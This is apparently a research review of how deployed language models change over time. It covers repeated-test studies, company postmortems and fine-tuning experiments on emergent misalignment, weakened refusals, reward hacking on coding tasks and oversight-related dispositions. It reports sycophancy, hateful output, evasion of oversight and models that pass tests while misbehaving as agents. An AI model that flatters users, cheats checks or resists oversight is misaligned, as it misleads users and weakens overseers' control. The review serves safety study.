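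The most likely cause is that OpenAI changed the model behind gpt-5-chat-latest, an alias it documented as pointing to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT was using. The result is therefore evidence of how much an alias can change in two months, not of whether a fixed snapshot would have changed. OpenAI may have changed the weights, the system prompt or something else.

GPT-4o's scores stayed roughly the same between August and October, which makes it less likely that a change in the grading or the simulated user caused the reversal. Chance is harder to rule out as a partial cause. Kimi K2's replies vary from run to run, and a different early reply can change the rest of the conversation. The test was run only once on each date, with one conversation per opening, so the normal variation in the totals is unknown. A reversal this large would be surprising from chance alone, but the ten-to-one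 ratio is approximate.

Because of such changes, a safety result for a model alias needs a date, and someone has to repeat the test. Kirgis and colleagues write that the changes make safety benchmarking "practically for naught", but that is too strong, since GPT-4o barely changed over the same period.

### Tests on many dates

A researcher who tests a model on only two dates can't tell a sudden change from a gradual one, or a lasting change from a one-day fluctuation. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, tested five chatbot configurations from Anthropic, Google and Mistral twice a day for 30 days, starting on 13 September 2026. He used the ordinary chat websites to ask each one to score the long-term effects of 40 presidential actions from −5 to +5, and of 15 hypothetical reforms from 1 to 5, and to give its confidence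 and a short reason.

Two runs on the same day differed by an average of 0.27 to 0.55 points per action. Runs on consecutive days differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20 points, probably because Vasilyev shuffled the list each day but used the same order for both of that day's runs. After that, the difference grew by only 0.06 to 0.14 points over more than three weeks for every configuration except Mistral's. Against this fairly steady background, he found three changes:

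- Mistral moved his account to a new interface on 27 September. The chatbot's average confidence in its scores for the actions fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5, and its comments became three to four times as long. On both measures, every day after the move fell outside the range of the days before it.
- Claude Sonnet 5 gave August 2026 as the end of its training data on six days, instead of the usual January. On those days its comments were about 16% longer and it expected less benefit from the reforms.
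- Claude Opus 5 became more neutral on five days between 15 and 21 September. At its High effort setting, it scored 8% of actions as zero, compared with 0.3% on the other days before 22 September. The episode ended on that day, when Anthropic released Opus 5.5.

The evidence for Mistral is the strongest, because the answers changed when the product visibly changed. A model's account of its own training data is unreliable, but Sonnet's changed on the same days as its answers. Vasilyev chose the five Opus days from the results, which exaggerates the significance of any difference. He therefore also compared all days before the Opus 5.5 release with all days after it, and 11 of 12 measures still differed significantly. He does not know the cause, and Anthropic's published system prompt for Opus 5 did not change during the test. These questions have no agreed right answers, so the changes are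 in behaviour, and capability may have been unaffected.

Longer studies have found a similar mixture. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season*, Cen and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models more than 12,000 questions almost daily from July to November 2024. According to Vasilyev, they found that the answers changed both gradually and suddenly, and that only some of the sudden changes coincided with known updates. He also describes a 36-week study by Nogueira and colleagues (2026), which found that the political answers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude shifted slightly to the right, often when a new model came out.

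Performance may also vary with the time of day. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave one physics problem to a fixed GPT-4o snapshot ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. Across 6,930 answers, the average score was 0.63 out of 1, with no significant upward or downward trend. But they report repeating cycles that accounted for about 20% of the variation and together moved the score by up to 0.14. They suggest that providers might run models more cheaply when demand is high, though they had no data on how OpenAI was serving the model.

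The evidence for these cycles is fairly weak. Each moved the score by only about 0.015 in either direction, while an average of ten answers varies by about 0.08 through chance alone. No peak appeared at exactly 24 hours, which the researchers attribute to daily patterns that differ between weekdays and weekends. Another team should repeat the test with more than one problem.

Daily rankings are even easier to overinterpret, because they can change by chance when the models haven't changed. If two unchanged models have an 80% and an 81% chance of answering each question correctly, the weaker one will come out ahead in about 40% of daily tests of 200 questions. *GardenBench* (2026), a set of small daily tests, ranked GPT-5.6 Sol above GPT-5.5 on 17 August 2026 and below it on 23 and 26 August. It treats such fluctuations as a sign that models may improve and degrade after release.

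### What a repeated test has to hold fixed

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, reviews several studies of deployed models, including those by Chen and Kirgis, and finds that none states how small a change it could have detected. To work this out, researchers need to test the same version against itself, which Kaplan calls a null test. They also need to control the following:

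- **Version name.** A dated snapshot is the right choice for finding out whether anything changes around fixed weights. An alias is the right choice for finding out what customers who use it will experience.
- **Prompt.** The wording and the order of the questions should stay the same, and the right answers should not all be "yes". Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asks models both whether they approve of an action and whether they oppose it, and also swaps the order of the options. This separates a model's judgement from a preference for a word or a position.
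- **Settings.** These include the temperature, the system prompt and the amount of reasoning. Kaplan deliberately altered a small model's behaviour by fine-tuning it, and the change was mostly invisible in its answers until he switched its reasoning off.
- **Interface.** Results from the API may not apply to the chat website, as GPT-4o's did not.
- **Grader.** The same person or model should grade the answers from both dates. Kaplan argues that a grader's biases then largely cancel out, unless the change is of a kind that the grader can't see.
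- **Time.** Researchers should test at the same hours, or spread their tests over the day and week.

Comparing answers question by question is also more sensitive than comparing two averages, and it reveals cases like the medical exam, where gains and losses partly offset each other. Software can automate much of this comparison, but only if the researchers have kept the original answers.

| Study | Version name | Prompt | Interface and settings | Grading | Repeats on one date |
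|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Two dated snapshots | Same | API, temperature 0.1 | Mostly automatic checks | Reported for GPT-3.5's survey answers |
| Kirgis and colleagues, August and October | Same alias | Same openings, different later messages | API | GPT-5 both times | None reported |
| Tschisgale and Wulff | One dated snapshot | Same | API, temperature 1 | Same marking scale | Ten every three hours |
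| Vasilyev | Same product names | Same items, new order each day | Chat websites, same modes until Mistral's changed | Models gave scores directly | Two a day |

Tschisgale and Wulff had the tightest controls but used only one problem, so they would have missed a change in any other skill. Vasilyev had less control over what he was testing, but his set-up was closest to what most people use.

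## Companies' own reports of updates that went wrong

When a hosted model starts to answer differently, the company running it is more likely than outsiders to find out why, because it knows what it changed and can undo the changes one at a time. Several companies have published their findings after a bad update. These accounts can explain individual failures well, but they can't show how common failures are. The companies also choose which failures to write about and what to leave out, and outsiders can rarely check these accounts.

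### GPT-4o and flattery

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions, a pattern known as sycophancy. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model supported even destructive ideas. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. The company changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, but OpenAI did not say how many of them used the faulty version.

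The fault was in the model's weights. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals to score the model's answers. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and made other changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

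In a made-up example of how this can happen, the main signal scores an honest answer 0.6 and a flattering one 0.4, while users' ratings score them 0.3 and 0.8. Three changes each reduce the main signal's weight by ten percentage points.

| Weight of the main signal | Reward for honesty | Reward for flattery |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (before the changes) | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| 80% (one change) | 0.54 | 0.48 |
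| 60% (all three) | 0.48 | 0.56 |

Any one change leaves honesty ahead, but all three together make flattery the better strategy.

OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and the update did well on its general tests. A small group of users who tried the update also seemed to like it, but this was weak evidence because OpenAI judged their reaction partly by thumbs-up ratings, which it had just trained the model to earn. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

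### Grok's instructions

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to posts on the social network X. Changes to its instructions caused three scandals in 2025.

In February, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X and looked at the reasoning it displayed. They found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had made the change without approval. Code reviewers had missed the change, according to eWeek, and xAI removed the instruction once users pointed it out.

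At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed Grok's system prompt again. For several hours, Grok brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects such as baseball. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) reports that the person had bypassed code review and that xAI did not name them. xAI then began publishing Grok's system prompts.

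In the worst incident, in July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had brought back a set of outdated instructions. xAI removed and varied parts of the instructions to see which ones mattered, a method called ablation. It blamed the instructions to be blunt, to reply in an engaging, human way and to match the tone of the post being answered, which in a thread full of hate speech meant producing more of it.

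The update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. on 8 July. xAI says it noticed the problem that morning, so it left Grok running for at least three hours afterwards. xAI's explanation may also be incomplete. Czopek (2025) points out in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that only days earlier xAI had publicly added an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Outsiders can't tell how much that line contributed. Publishing the system prompt gives limited protection if other code can add instructions to it.

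### Serving faults at Anthropic

In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving software made its Claude models give worse answers, although the models' weights had not changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the faults in unusual detail.

The longest-lasting problem was a routing error. From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made this more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got a long run of bad answers while others had none. Among customers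 who reached Claude through Amazon, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a configuration error on servers using Google's TPU chips. The error sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English answer. The problem lasted until 28 August for the two Opus 4 models and until 2 September for Sonnet 4.

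A repair exposed the third fault. In December 2024, engineers found that the most probable token sometimes disappeared from the list of candidates when the temperature was zero, and added a workaround. They later traced the problem to parts of the calculation that ran at different numerical precisions and could rank different tokens highest. In late August 2025 (Anthropic gives both the 25th and the 26th), they fixed this and removed the workaround. Unknown to them, the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. With certain batch sizes and model configurations, that method returned completely wrong results.

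In the toy customer-service program described earlier, the top token, "look up the order", has a probability of 0.637. If the bug drops it and the software rescales the other probabilities, the program will escalate the case 56% of the time instead of 20%. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, depending on how the server had grouped it with others. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and removed the faulty code there on 4 September. It did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported similar symptoms.

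Anthropic says its tests were too noisy to detect these problems, and that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had seen the faults. Low misrouting rates make detection even harder. If misrouting cut the chance of a correct answer from 80% to 60%, misrouting 0.8% of questions would lower the average score by 0.16 points, while chance alone typically moves the score on a 1,000-question test by about 1.3 points. Even at the peak, when 16% were misrouted, the drop would be only 3.2 points.

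The public account of these faults grew over several weeks. An early notice, which Willison quotes on his programming blog, described a problem with Opus 4.1 lasting 56.5 hours and added that Opus 4 was also affected. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, records that by 9 September Anthropic had added a month-long fault in "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests and a shorter one in Haiku 3.5. The full report of 17 September gave the figures of 16% and 30%. Anyone who read only the first notice would have greatly underestimated the damage.

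### Three overlapping changes to Claude Code

In spring 2026 users again complained that Claude had got worse, this time mainly in Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. Developers who called the models directly through the API were unaffected.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes worked for so long before answering that the program seemed to have frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but much shorter waits. Anthropic explained the change in a message inside the program. Users soon said that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, but most did not change the setting, even after Anthropic made it easier to find. The company restored the higher default on 7 April.

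The second change, on 26 March, was supposed to make it cheaper and faster to resume an old session. The model's written reasoning normally stays in the conversation, where it can refer to it later. Servers also keep a temporary copy of the processed conversation, called a cache, to avoid processing everything again for each request. The new code worked as follows:

1. When a session had been idle for more than an hour, the cached copy had expired, so the server would have to process the whole conversation again.
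2. To shorten it, the software deleted the older reasoning. It was meant to do this once.
3. Because of a bug, it kept doing so on every later turn, leaving only the most recent block of reasoning.
4. The model could still see its edits and commands, but not why it had made them. It repeated itself and chose odd tools.

The repeated deletions also stopped the server from reusing its cache. Anthropic believes this is why some customers reached their usage limits unusually fast. The bug had passed human and automated code review, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in resumed sessions, and two unrelated internal experiments made it hard to reproduce. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause, and fixed it on 10 April.

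On 16 April, Anthropic added a word limit to the system prompt because its new model, Opus 4.7, tended to write too much. The limit was 25 words between tool calls (the steps in which the model runs a command or edits a file) and 100 words in the final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of tests had found no regression. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran a wider set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure their effects. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the limit on 20 April.

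A drop on one test out of many could be due to chance, because the more tests a company runs, the more likely it is that at least one score will fall. Chance is a less likely explanation here because both models' scores fell, though both may have done worse on the same few questions.

The overlap explains why users seemed to be describing a vague general decline. Someone who kept the default effort and never left a session idle would have had worse results from 4 March to 7 April. Someone who chose high effort but often returned to idle sessions would have had trouble from 26 March to 10 April. Restoring the default on 7 April would not have helped the second user, which could have suggested that effort had never been the problem. The word limit was introduced on the same day as Opus 4.7, so users could easily have blamed the new model. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality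 Complaints* (2026) describes very different symptoms depending on when people used the program and which features they relied on.

Mint's *Did Anthropic 'dumb down' Claude Code?* reports that some users suspected Anthropic of cutting costs. Anthropic denies ever degrading its models intentionally. But all three changes were meant to make the product faster or reduce the tokens it used, and Anthropic knew that lower effort would reduce quality somewhat. These users were therefore partly right about what had happened, even if saving money was not the motive.

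### The cases side by side

| Change | When it was live | What changed | Share affected | Who noticed | Why checks missed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 24–29 April 2025 | Weights | Not disclosed | Users and OpenAI | No test for flattery |
| Grok, misinformation | Ended about 23 February 2025 | System prompt | Not disclosed | Users | Reviewers overlooked it |
| Grok, South Africa | Several hours, 14 May 2025 | System prompt | Not disclosed | Users | Somebody bypassed review |
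| Grok, Hitler | 16 hours, 7–8 July 2025 | Code that added old instructions | Not disclosed | Users and xAI | Not explained |
| Claude, wrong servers | 5 August–4 September 2025, up to two weeks longer on other companies' platforms | Routing | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, 16% at peak | Users | Noisy tests |
| Claude, stray characters | 25 August–2 September 2025 | Serving software | Not disclosed | Users | No test for odd characters |
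| Claude, lost top token | 25 or 26 August–12 September 2025 | Serving software | Not disclosed | Users and Anthropic | Fault came and went |
| Claude Code, lower effort | 4 March–7 April 2026 | Default setting | Users who kept the default (most) | Users | Anthropic accepted a small measured loss |
| Claude Code, lost reasoning | 26 March–10 April 2026 | Product software | Sessions resumed after an hour | Users | Rare condition, hard to reproduce |
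| Claude Code, word limit | 16–20 April 2026 | System prompt | Not disclosed | Users, then wider tests | Tests too narrow |

Only one of these ten changes altered the model's weights. Anthropic's serving faults did not, so a dated snapshot would not have protected customers from them. The changes to Grok and Claude Code were in the products built around the models, so testing the models alone could not have found them.

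The Grok incidents in May and July lasted less than a day, while the routing error and the lower effort setting lasted about a month. Grok's replies were shocking and public, so thousands of people could see the same bad answer. A Claude Code user who gets a mediocre program sees only that one result and may reasonably blame the prompt, the task or bad luck.

Users' complaints played a part in every case, but this partly reflects which cases become public. If a company's tests catch a fault before release, it has little reason to publish a long explanation, so these reports can't show how often internal tests succeed. They do show that complaints can reveal faults that tests missed, though slowly. Anthropic says in both of its reports that the early complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. Complaints are also poor evidence of a cause, since users could not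 have known that a bad answer came from a routing error or a deleted block of reasoning.

### Two further cases from 2026

A company can also detect a decline in its tests and decide to accept it. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model in the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's safety document, the updated model made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six measures, though fewer than the August model, GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI gave the error rates only in a graph, without exact figures.

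On HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions, answers became 12% shorter and the length-adjusted score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. The score on a harder version of HealthBench fell from 27.2 to 22.8, and the score on a mental health test fell from 51.7 to 48.7. The updated model's mental health score has a standard error of about 1 point. If the old score was equally uncertain, the 3-point drop is a little over twice the standard error of the difference, so the drop is probably real but its size is uncertain.

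The other case was a verbal habit that grew over several releases. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in metaphors. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025. OpenAI looked for verbal tics after users complained that the model was overfamiliar, but the goblins did not seem alarming until GPT-5.4 mentioned them much more often.

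OpenAI traced ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to "Nerdy", an optional personality. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times the rate in other responses. A reward meant to encourage a playful style tended to score answers higher if they contained "goblin" or "gremlin". OpenAI applied this reward only when the model was using the Nerdy prompt, but during training the habit grew by nearly the same proportion without the prompt.

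Synthetic data probably helped the habit of mentioning goblins spread. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and says that reusing a model's answers as training data can reinforce such a habit. It withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

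## Fine-tuning experiments on how one change alters unrelated behaviour

All of a model's behaviour depends on the same weights, so fine-tuning for one kind of answer may also alter replies to quite different prompts. This is why mentions of goblins could spread beyond OpenAI's Nerdy personality. To study such side effects, researchers fine-tune one copy of a model on narrow data with a known flaw and another on a sound version of the same data, then ask both about something else.

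### Insecure code and harmful answers

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with code that contained security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, mention replies that told users to electrocute themselves or suggested violence to make quick money. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. "Emergent" here means that the model generalised from narrow training in a way nobody intended, not that the behaviour appears as models get larger.

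*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley's team had picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. The fairer figure is 6%, the rate on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Betley's team also fine-tuned models on secure code, and on insecure code that the user had requested for an educational purpose. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that neither produced the effect. The educational version is the more informative control because its code also had security flaws, which suggests that the model learned something about the apparent motive for writing bad code. However, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of open models by Dickson in which the educational version also raised misalignment above the unmodified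 model's rate. Rates in that study were very low, at 0.07% before training and 0.68% after training on insecure code.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained each on secure and insecure code with two random seeds. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned on insecure code with both seeds, and three more did so with one seed. In the affected runs, the models had learned 93% of the coding task on average before the misalignment became statistically significant, so they recommend stopping training early. A checkpoint with no statistically significant misalignment could still be slightly misaligned. Stopping early did not prevent misalignment from training on reckless medical advice, which affected all 12 models and appeared when they had learned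 only about 39% of the task. However, the misalignment test included questions about safety and harm, so the behaviour it measured was less clearly unrelated to the medical training.

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 data sets and found no clear relationship between model size and the increase in harmful behaviour. Their largest model had 70 billion parameters, so this doesn't contradict a threshold above 200 billion. They measured eight harmful behaviours separately, including deception and discrimination, and excluded questions from the same subject area as the training data. Models fine-tuned on harmless answers to the same training prompts showed almost no increase in these behaviours.

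Their results also show how a single score can miss a change. After training on insecure code, the models gave no misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions, but discriminatory answers increased by 18% of the maximum possible increase, which is equivalent to a rise from 10% to about 26%. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and data only once, so some differences between models could be due to the random seed.

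### Why a narrow lesson spreads

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in areas such as health, law and car maintenance, then looked inside the model for the cause of the resulting misalignment. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a version trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first. Versions trained on correct advice did not become misaligned.

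The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many features, some of which people can interpret. They compared the features before and after fine-tuning and found one that became much more active in misaligned models. In ordinary text, it responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Increasing it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and reducing it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them. Because they changed the feature directly, this is good evidence that it helps cause the behaviour.

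A plausible explanation is that pre-training teaches a model to imitate many sorts of people, and fine-tuning on bad advice makes it more likely to write like an untrustworthy one. This would also explain why an educational purpose matters, since a teacher might write insecure code for good reasons. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some other features become weaker during the harmful training, and strengthening them again can restore good behaviour.

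*Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead describes the effect as an erosion of the model's existing safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that started out better aligned deteriorated more, which supports this view, though these models also had more alignment to lose. But lost refusal training can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues saw just as much misalignment after fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests.

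The damage was easy to reverse in at least one case. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that fine-tuning the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code returned its misalignment score to 0%.

### Harmless data that weakens refusals

Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less safe. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 on ordinary collections of instructions and helpful answers. They gave the models 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate each reply from 1 to 5. The figures are the share of replies with the worst rating.

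| Model and training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Adding 250 examples of safe behaviour to the Alpaca data reduced the rate from 31.8% to 21.8%. Adding 1,000 did no better, and the resulting 22.1% was still four times the rate before fine-tuning.

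Later work finds the same problem in newer models. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) repeats the Dolly experiment on Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen2.5 models and reports a substantial increase in harmful replies. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), even fine-tuning on school mathematics problems made two small models considerably less safe, although harmful data reduced safety more.

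This differs from emergent misalignment because the user has to ask for something harmful. According to *DataShield* (2026), the fine-tuned model still detects harmful requests but has become more compliant in general. That makes sense if the new training data contains thousands of examples of doing what the user asks and none of refusing.

### Kaplan's test with known doses

Most of these studies compare a model trained on harmful data with one trained on harmless data. That comparison doesn't show how much harmful data it takes to change behaviour, or how small a change the test could detect. Kaplan investigated both using two small open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which can't. He fine-tuned them on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful, keeping the questions and the amount of training the same.

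He then asked the models about subjects other than medicine:

- **Self-interest.** 30 questions test whether the model declines resources, access or influence that its task doesn't require.
- **Oversight.** 30 questions test whether it accepts being stopped or modified.
- **Harmful requests.** 35 requests from a public benchmark test whether it refuses.

Each question in the first two sets came in six wordings. Because answers to six versions of one question tend to agree, Kaplan counted them as one piece of evidence when calculating margins of error. Another language model classified the answers.

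Each version of a model answered every question twice, so Kaplan could compare the two sets of answers. On self-interest, they differed significantly in 2 of 40 cases, as expected from chance. The smallest change the test could reliably detect was about 3 percentage points in Qwen with reasoning on, and 6.5 to 11 points in Qwen with reasoning off and in Llama, whose answers varied more.

The first three rows give the percentage-point change in the share of acceptable self-interest answers, compared with the same model trained only on correct advice. The last row gives an internal measure of power-seeking in Qwen, as a percentage of its change under fully harmful training.

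| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |
| Qwen, internal measure | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |

With reasoning on, Qwen seemed unaffected until 90% of the advice it was fine-tuned on was harmful. But its internal state changed steadily as the harmful share rose, and when Kaplan switched reasoning off, its answers did too. At 75% harmful advice, the model passed the test with reasoning on, but its share of acceptable answers was 30 points lower with reasoning off.

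The internal measure tracks how far the model's activity moves in a direction associated with power-seeking. Training on correct advice alone moved it about twice as far as the harmful content then did, without making the self-interest answers worse, so the measure can't establish harm by itself. Kaplan took these readings with reasoning off, so they show what the model had learned rather than what it would say after reasoning.

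A little reasoning kept most of the change out of the answers. In a separate run with 75% harmful data, the drop was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points with 256 tokens of reasoning. Kaplan found little sign that the model was reaching bad conclusions in its reasoning and then concealing them, since fewer than 2% of replies combined misaligned reasoning with an acceptable answer. One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning and so mainly changed how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also bring back the effects of the model's original safety training. Nearly all of Qwen's answers were acceptable with reasoning on, which leaves little room for differences to show, but this can't account for a gap of 30 points.

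Even the fully harmful training would not have shown up in an overall score. In a preliminary run with reasoning on, the combined score for seven kinds of behaviour fell by 2.6 points, within the margin of error, while self-interest answers worsened by about 18 points.

Larger models may respond differently. Kaplan trained most versions only once, so the jump may not come at exactly 90%. Two language models rated his questions 6 out of 7 on average for how much they looked like a test. Answers to the most test-like self-interest questions changed no more or less than answers to the others, but a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could still pass.

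### What this means for routine updates

Kaplan did not test any provider's updates, and a company has no reason to train an assistant on data that is mostly bad medical advice. Providers can also add safety training afterwards and test the result. The size of the changes in these experiments therefore does not indicate how often or how far commercial models drift.

Small amounts of bad data may have little effect. Kaplan detected no change in self-interest answers with reasoning on when 1% to 7.5% of the data was harmful, and at 7.5% the internal measure of power-seeking hadn't changed either. Wang and colleagues found that training on data written by people caused broad misalignment only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned one had become slightly incoherent. But checking data for harmful content is not enough, because training on harmless data can also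 make a model lose refusals, and subliminal learning can pass on a trait through apparently unrelated data.

Reinforcement learning on coding tasks is closer to what providers routinely do. Wang and colleagues found that models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks showed more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. Kaplan describes a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model showed misalignment on six evaluations after learning to cheat in this way. Further safety training on chat prompts made it look aligned in chat, but it still misbehaved when it carried out tasks as an agent. A provider that updates a model's coding skills therefore has reason to test its honesty too, in the settings where customers use it.

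Kaplan's results also suggest that, without changing the weights, a provider could expose a behaviour change it had missed. Reducing Qwen's reasoning from 4,096 tokens to 256 made little difference in the 75% harmful condition, but removing it made a large difference. If larger models behave the same way, slightly lowering the default reasoning effort is unlikely to expose such a change, but routing some requests to a mode without reasoning could.

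## Statistical tests for whether a hosted model has changed

A two-sample test can compare a deployed system's answers from two dates. It assumes that the system gives each possible answer with the same probability on both dates, then calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. At the usual 5% level, the tester concludes that the system has changed if chance would do this less than 5% of the time, and so gets a false alarm in about one in 20 tests of an unchanged system. The power of the test is its chance of detecting a real change of a given size.

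### How many questions an accuracy test needs

Accuracy is the obvious thing to compare, but small changes in it take many questions to detect. If the tester draws a fresh random set of questions on each date, a standard formula gives the number needed per date:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true accuracies, 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and 0.84 sets the power at 80%. Detecting a fall from 84% to 80% takes about 1,440 questions on each date, and detecting a fall from 84% to 83% takes about 21,600.

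The questions must also be independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examined DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Because answers about the same passage tend to be right or wrong together, the true margin of error was three times the one calculated by assuming independence. The test was therefore only as informative as about 1,000 independent questions.

Pairing, or asking the same questions on both dates, removes the risk that one set is harder. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that pairing typically cuts the variance of the difference roughly in half. That would reduce the 1,440 questions to about 720. Two versions of one model probably agree on more questions than two unrelated models do, so the reduction could be larger.

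Repeating each question reduces the noise further, because much of what remains comes from the model's random choice of tokens. On HumanEval's 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two models with about 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with many repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Even a large accuracy test can miss a change in a model if newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones, as many did in GPT-4's medical exam answers. Other methods therefore compare the outputs directly, without scoring them for correctness.

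### Comparing sampled texts

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare what a system writes with what a reference system writes. The reference can be the same endpoint at an earlier date or, for an open model, the published weights. The main version of the test has four steps:

1. Choose 25 prompts, such as the openings of Wikipedia passages, and collect about ten continuations of each from both systems.
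2. For every pair of continuations of the same prompt, count the positions at which they have the same token.
3. Calculate the distance between the systems, which is the average match within the first sample, plus the average match within the second, minus twice the average match between the two.
4. Shuffle all the texts into two random groups many times and recalculate the distance. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance as large as the real one, conclude that the systems differ.

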